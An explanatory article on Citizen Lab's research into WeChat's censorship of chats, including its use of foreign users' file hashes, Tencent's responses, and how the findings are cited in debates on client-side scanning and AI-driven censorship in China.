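WeChat lets users recall a message within two minutes of sending it, and its help pages advised users in the European Union to remove personal information from chats this way. On January 7, 2020, the testers sent five new forbidden documents among foreign accounts and recalled each one immediately. An hour later they sent the same documents to the group with the China-registered account, and WeChat blocked all five. They repeated the test two days later with an account registered to a Belgian number and a connection through Belgium, and WeChat again blocked all five.

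A hash can't be turned back into a document, and the researchers couldn't tell whether WeChat linked the hash to the sender's account. But recalling the message didn't remove the hash.

### What the foreign files added

The Citizen Lab wrote that WeChat used foreign users' files to "train and build up" its censorship system. The experiments only showed WeChat adding hashes to an index, although "train" suggests machine learning. The test files were all variants of a text and a few pictures that WeChat already blocked. No experiment tested whether a file from abroad could lead WeChat to add a new picture to its image blocklist or a new phrase to its keyword list.

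For documents, this meant that China-registered users lost the one delivery they would otherwise have received. If two people in Toronto exchanged a forbidden document and one of them then sent the same file to a relative with a China-registered account, it would not arrive.

The researchers saw no political blocking between foreign accounts. They couldn't test chat text, because their method relied on the hash index and WeChat checks text against keywords. The results came from a few days between November 2019 and January 2020, so the practice could have been new or years old. The researchers found no evidence that the Chinese government had directed it, and they didn't learn whether Tencent shared foreign users' messages with the government.

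### Three possible explanations

The Citizen Lab suggested three reasons why Tencent might have built the system this way:

- Tencent may have wanted material from abroad to help it comply with Chinese rules. Users in China can't freely discuss forbidden subjects, so their messages may contain too few examples.
- It may have been simpler to analyse every file than to separate those sent between foreign accounts.
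- Tencent may have been checking foreign accounts for other material, such as terrorism or pornography, and added political hashes as a side effect.

The separate indexes for group and one-to-one chat are slight evidence against the first explanation, because a company trying to collect as many hashes as possible would presumably have shared them between the two indexes.

Some later evidence supports the third. In its *WeChat DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2025), which covers users in the European Union, Tencent says it uses machine learning models and hand-written rules to detect material such as nudity, fraud and gambling. Its automated tools made 698,763 moderation decisions between February 17 and December 31, 2024, of which 586,559 concerned "account integrity" and only 3,097 concerned nudity or sexual content. These figures count warnings, restrictions and suspensions, not blocked files.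 They show that Tencent ran automated checks on foreign accounts in 2024, but not that the same system was analysing chat files in 2019.

### Tencent's answers

The researchers also read WeChat's policies and asked Tencent about the practice. The terms for foreign accounts allowed the company to review content and gave it a broad licence to use content to develop its services. The Citizen Lab thought Tencent could plausibly cite these clauses to justify the analysis, but found no clear basis for passing the resulting hashes to the Chinese side of the business.

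On November 29, 2019, one researcher used Canada's privacy law to request their personal data from Tencent's offices in Singapore and Shenzhen. The researcher asked specifically about MD5 hashes and whether Tencent had used their files to detect violations by users in China. Staff in Singapore asked for up to eight pieces of identifying information and then directed the researcher to an export tool. The resulting file contained account details, contacts and login devices, but nothing about hashes. The Singapore office didn't answer a follow-up letter, and the Shenzhen office never replied.

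The researchers sent separate questions to the international data protection office on January 20, 2020, and a reminder on February 3. The Citizen Lab's report says the office never acknowledged them, but Inquirer Technology's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020) says WeChat acknowledged them in February. Both report that the researchers got no answers.

Tencent responded publicly the day after the report came out. According to Digital Trends' *WeChat reportedly spying on foreigners to feed censorship algorithms in China*, it told the broadcaster CNBC that it took the report seriously and that "all content shared among international users of WeChat is private". The quoted statement doesn't explain how, in the experiments, a file sent only between Canadian accounts could cause WeChat to block a different file sent to a China-registered account. It also doesn't rule out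 analysis by Tencent's own software, since a company can analyse messages that it keeps private from other people.

Australian senators raised the matter again in July 2023. A Senate committee asked WeChat whether the Citizen Lab's findings were accurate and whether the practice extended to Australian users, in a list of 53 questions published in *The Questions WeChat must answer* (Paterson, 2023). The journalist Su-Lin Tan reported that WeChat, in its written reply, described chats as private and said Beijing could not monitor or censor them. These statements concern government access, which the 2020 experiments had not tested.

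The privacy policy in WeChat's *Steps to Protect Your Privacy*, updated on April 7, 2026, now requires users who switch between a mainland Chinese number and a foreign one to convert their account to match, so the earlier finding that an account stays under Chinese filtering after a change of number may no longer hold. According to the policy, WeChat also checks users' content for compliance with its rules and deletes files sent in chat from its servers after 120 hours. In the 2018 tests, most hashes lasted much longer than that.

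## How the studies are cited as a precedent for AI censorship

The idea that WeChat's filter learns from its users came partly from the researchers. In 2019, Jeffrey Knockel told the South China Morning Post that people were building the blocklist's database by sending pictures, which he called a form of "outsourcing". The newspaper reported that the app could expand its own blacklist of images without human involvement. That is true of the hash index, but the study didn't show WeChat adding new pictures to the list it uses for visual matching. The University of Toronto news item *Citizen Lab research outlines how WeChat uses high-tech algorithms to censor images* called the system "cutting-edge technology", although the MD5 hash function at its centre dates from 1991.

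In 2020 the researchers began to use the word "train", writing on the Citizen Lab's question-and-answer page about the foreign accounts that WeChat uses their messages "to train censorship algorithms". On the same page they describe text scans, blocklist comparisons and stored MD5 hashes, none of which is training in the machine-learning sense.

To train a model is to adjust its internal numbers, $\theta$, until its answers fit a set of labelled examples:

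$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L\bigl(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is a file, $y_i$ is its label (forbidden or allowed), $f_\theta$ is the model, and $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers. Training changes how the model treats later files, including files it has never seen. Adding a file $x$ to the hash index $H$ is a much smaller change:

$$H \leftarrow H \cup \{\text{MD5}(x)\}.$$

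This affects only files with the same hash. The 2020 tests are consistent with that, since new forbidden documents still arrived the first time they were sent, even after WeChat had analysed dozens of others. A model could still have been learning from the files in the background, but no experiment tested for this.

The Star (2020) correctly reported that WeChat added the hashes of sensitive files to a blacklist. Android Police and Android Authority's *WeChat appears to be spying on foreigners' chats to fuel censorship algorithm* (2020) also mentioned the hashes, but both added that WeChat fed the flagged content to a "machine-learning system". The Citizen Lab's report describes no such system. The two articles use almost the same sentence, so the error probably comes from a single misreading.

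### Filtering private chat

The simplest claim based on the studies is that a company can automatically censor private conversations in an app with over a billion users. The evidence for this is good. The testers had only a few accounts, but the filter ran on Tencent's servers and depended on how an account was registered, so there is little reason to think theirs were unusual. In its 2020 report, Citizen Lab cites a figure of 45 billion WeChat messages a day, or about 520,000 a second.

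The claim that AI did the filtering is harder to support. Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that WeChat and other large platforms adopted "AI-driven censorship tools" that use machine learning, sentiment analysis and image recognition. He may be right about the platforms today, but in its experiments Citizen Lab found no sign of sentiment analysis, and the only image recognition it found was OCR and visual matching.

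People who work in Chinese censorship also use "AI" loosely. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, quote a 2020 filing by the live-streaming company Huya about its "AI-backed" screening, which compares images, sound and text with the company's databases. They also quote a content reviewer at a large search engine, who said in 2024 that AI blocked a lot of material "through keyword filtering" before reviewers saw it. This usage is broad enough to include WeChat's chat filter and any other program that searches messages for words on a list.

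### The debate about scanning phones

Privacy researchers have used the WeChat findings in an argument about client-side scanning, in which a phone or computer checks its owner's files against a list of forbidden material. It is usually used to find known images of child sexual abuse in services with end-to-end encryption. Critics fear that governments would add political material to the list.

Within days of the Citizen Lab's report, Riana Pfefferkorn argued in *Client-Side Scanning and Winnie-the-Pooh Redux (Plus Some Thoughts on Zoom)* (2020) that if country A has a company build a scanner for child abuse images only, country B can then demand that the company also scan for political speech. If the company refuses, country B can arrest its local staff or shut it out of the market. Country B might even get the company to train the scanner on messages sent in country A. Pfefferkorn noted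 that WeChat's own scanning seemed to happen on the server, so WeChat illustrated what a government might want from client-side scanning but was not an example of it.

Pfefferkorn also wrote that China already had a hash database of political content "teed up and ready to go". The MD5 index would be a poor starting point for another app, because it matches only exact copies. The blocklist for visual matching would be more useful, if the other app could use its fingerprints.

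The argument reached a wider audience in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Kulshrestha and Mayer had designed a similar system in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021), with an option to hide the list of hashes from users. They then warned against the idea in *The Washington Post*. According to Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's*, they had realised that a service could swap in any other database without its users knowing. They said the danger was not hypothetical because WeChat "already uses content matching to identify dissident material" (quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Who Built Similar System Explain*).

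This citation uses the findings carefully, since it refers to "content matching" and doesn't mention AI. The findings show that the technique works for political censorship, but not that a child-protection system turned into a political one, because the Citizen Lab had no evidence that Tencent first built its filter for another purpose. The pornography example in Intel's 2016 article is at most a hint of an earlier purpose.

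Apple answered that its database came from child safety groups and that employees would review an account only after 30 matches. Both safeguards depend on Apple keeping its policy, and the critics doubted it would.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the best-known technical critique of client-side scanning, doesn't mention WeChat. Its Chinese example is Green Dam, a program that the Chinese government ordered onto all new PCs in 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Parsons's *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* uses a British example. British internet providers had a system for blocking child abuse material, and a court decision led them to use it against copyright infringement too. Both are better precedents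 than WeChat for a filter that goes beyond its stated purpose, and Green Dam also ran on people's own computers.

Abelson and colleagues also distinguish perceptual hashing from machine learning. Some press coverage of WeChat blurred the two. In the 2018 tests, WeChat's visual filter behaved more like perceptual hashing.

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a later survey of the field, gets the WeChat research wrong. It warns of "poisoning attacks", in which someone slips hashes of political material into a database meant for something else, and cites the 2020 research as some evidence that this may be happening in China through client-side scanning. WeChat's scanning was server-side, and Tencent's own system, not an outsider, added the hashes.

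### Using people abroad

The Citizen Lab wrote that, to its knowledge, WeChat was the only social media platform that monitored one group of users to strengthen the censorship of another. This practice may be the studies' most original finding, though the experiments showed it only for file hashes. The Citizen Lab also raised the possibility that WeChat could use foreign users' conversations about COVID-19 to expand its domestic blocklist.

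Writers on AI governance seem to cite the studies much less than privacy researchers do, even when they discuss censorship. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) warns of authoritarian "lock-in", in which surveillance and censorship help a regime stay in power. Its Chinese examples are the monitoring of dissidents and the repression of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper and hides who is accountable for them, and it uses China's Social Credit System as an example of mass surveillance. WeChat's filter also made censorship cheap and hard to trace, but it relied largely on word lists and stored fingerprints, so it is an awkward example for a paper about AI.

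### One message and three kinds of filter

A case from September 2025 shows why a keyword rule is easily mistaken for more sophisticated filtering. A microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality" (長生不老). The message appeared in the desktop app but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tried the phrase and found that WeChat blocked it.

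Law uses the case to introduce an essay on AI-enabled censorship, but a new entry in a keyword list would explain it just as well as AI. In 2016, WeChat used its keyword filter to handle Xi's "loosen clothing" mistake in the same way within days.

Somebody would have to test other messages to see the difference between the methods. Suppose one person jokes that Xi wants 長生不老, a second makes the same joke without the phrase, saying that a certain leader plans to outlive all his successors, and a third retells a folk tale about an emperor who seeks 長生不老. The table shows what each kind of filter would probably do with these messages.

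| Filter | What it needs in advance | Joke with the phrase | Joke in other words | Folk tale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule: 長生不老 | The phrase on a list | Blocks | Delivers | Blocks |
| Keyword combination: Xi's name + 長生不老 | Both fragments on a list | Blocks | Delivers | Delivers |
| Match with a blocklist of pictures or file hashes | A stored fingerprint of the same picture or file | Blocks only a listed picture or file | Delivers | Delivers |
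| Language model | Instructions or a few examples, and knowledge of the incident | Probably blocks | May block | Probably delivers |

The image blocklist can't check ordinary chat text. It would matter if people shared the joke as a cartoon, but it would miss a redrawn version. If the phrase appeared in the picture, OCR could read it, and the filter would then check it against a keyword list.

Only the language model has a chance of stopping the second joke while letting the folk tale through. To do that, it has to infer who "a certain leader" is and why his age is funny. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, 45 billion messages a day would produce about 45 million false alarms. Batke and Edelson report that front-line reviewers at one search engine each check more than 10,000 items a day. At that rate, Tencent would need about 4,500 reviewers a day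 just to check the false alarms, or it would have to let the errors stand.

### Language models in Chinese censorship

The best-documented connection between language models and Chinese censorship is the censorship of the models' own answers. Companies have to register chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration. They restrict a model's training data or train it to give approved answers, and a separate program cuts off live conversations that contain sensitive words. At the software company Qihoo 360, human reviewers also read chats and update the blocklist.

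The second stage closely resembles WeChat's keyword filter. Batke and Edelson add that the live check is missing when somebody runs a Chinese chatbot on a foreign server, though some of the censorship built into the model remains. The WeChat studies are much less useful for understanding this built-in censorship, because WeChat's filter could stop a message but not replace it, while a trained chatbot can give a slanted answer that looks complete.

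Companies could also use language models to judge what people write to each other. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn to detect political dissent accurately from only a few samples.

Recent evidence about Tencent doesn't settle whether it does this. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, wrote in December 2025 that it had archived over 45 million WeChat posts and that WeChat had since censored more than 700,000 of them, about 1.6 percent. The group checks whether each post is still online and uses the error message to tell censorship from deletion by the author. This method can't show whether a word list, a trained model or an employee flagged the post.

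Tencent has improved its text filter in at least one way. Chinese users often replace a forbidden word with another that sounds the same, and as late as 2015 this kept posts online about three times as long. By 2021 Tencent and the search company Baidu were checking for such substitutes, according to Batke and Edelson. They could do this with a table of pronunciations, so the change isn't evidence of machine learning either.

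### How far the comparison holds

The studies are most useful as evidence about the companies' incentives. Batke and Edelson point out that a complete official list of forbidden words would give companies an excuse for missing anything that wasn't on it. Liability under vague rules probably pushed WeChat to over-block, and it would put the same pressure on a company that replaced its lists with a language model. That company would also have the same reasons to hide the blocking from users, as WeChat and other Chinese platforms have come to do.

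However, Batke and Edelson also cite research by Blake Miller, who examined censored posts and company chat logs from the social network Weibo and found that platforms sometimes disobeyed censorship orders because they wanted to keep users engaged. WeChat's over-blocking may therefore be a poor guide to platforms that use public posts to compete for attention.

The technical comparison is weaker. The testers could isolate the characters that caused a block because WeChat's rules were fixed at any given moment. Whether a language model blocks a message can depend on the whole message or on earlier ones, so there may be no such characters to find, and the same methods might not work. A model could also wrongly block a sentence that contains no forbidden word, and outsiders would have trouble working out why.

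The studies also don't show how much of the censorship work people did. A report that Batke and Edelson cite counted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship jobs in China between 2015 and 2022. It found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had much effect on recruitment. Law describes software screening content first and people deciding the ambiguous cases.

### Whether censorship starves the censor of data

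Eddie Yang, a researcher at Purdue University, has argued that repression limits how well AI can censor. Machine learning needs examples, and people who fear punishment stop saying what they think or disguise it, so a more repressive state has less data to train its models on. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of Yang's paper, which reports an experiment with data on censorship in China. AI censored less accurately as existing censorship and repression rose. Yang later called this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

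Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) connects the argument to the older problem that rulers who suppress dissent lose track of what people believe, which is why some run secret opinion polls or set up petition systems. Yang asks whether machine learning solves this problem.

The argument about a shortage of examples hardly applies to the WeChat system that the Citizen Lab tested. A keyword rule needs only one phrase and a hash index needs only one copy of a file, so the shortage does little to hinder a censor who has already found the item. However, a list can't block a phrase that nobody has thought to add.

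If Tencent were training a model, files from abroad could be valuable. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and a colleague, says that data from democracies help repressive AI in authoritarian states. Law doubts that they help much, because people on X or Facebook don't use the coded language of Chinese platforms, and cites simulation studies in which adding such data didn't make up for the bias. WeChat's foreign users might be a better source than users of X or Facebook, since many of them presumably write in Chinese to people who know the same slang. This suggests a plausible motive for the "train" reading of the 2020 report, but it isn't evidence that Tencent trained anything.

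*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the opposite effect. Data from state surveillance speed up AI research, better AI improves surveillance and censorship, and these produce more and better data. Both effects could be real if they concern different kinds of data, since people can keep their opinions to themselves but can't easily avoid being filmed in the street.

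Language models weaken Yang's argument in another way. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* pointed out that a model already trained on a great deal of text may need only a few examples of what to block. Much of that text can come from places where people criticise China freely. New slang would still be a problem, because the censor has to notice it before supplying examples. Law therefore advises Chinese people who post on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn coded phrases from their posts.
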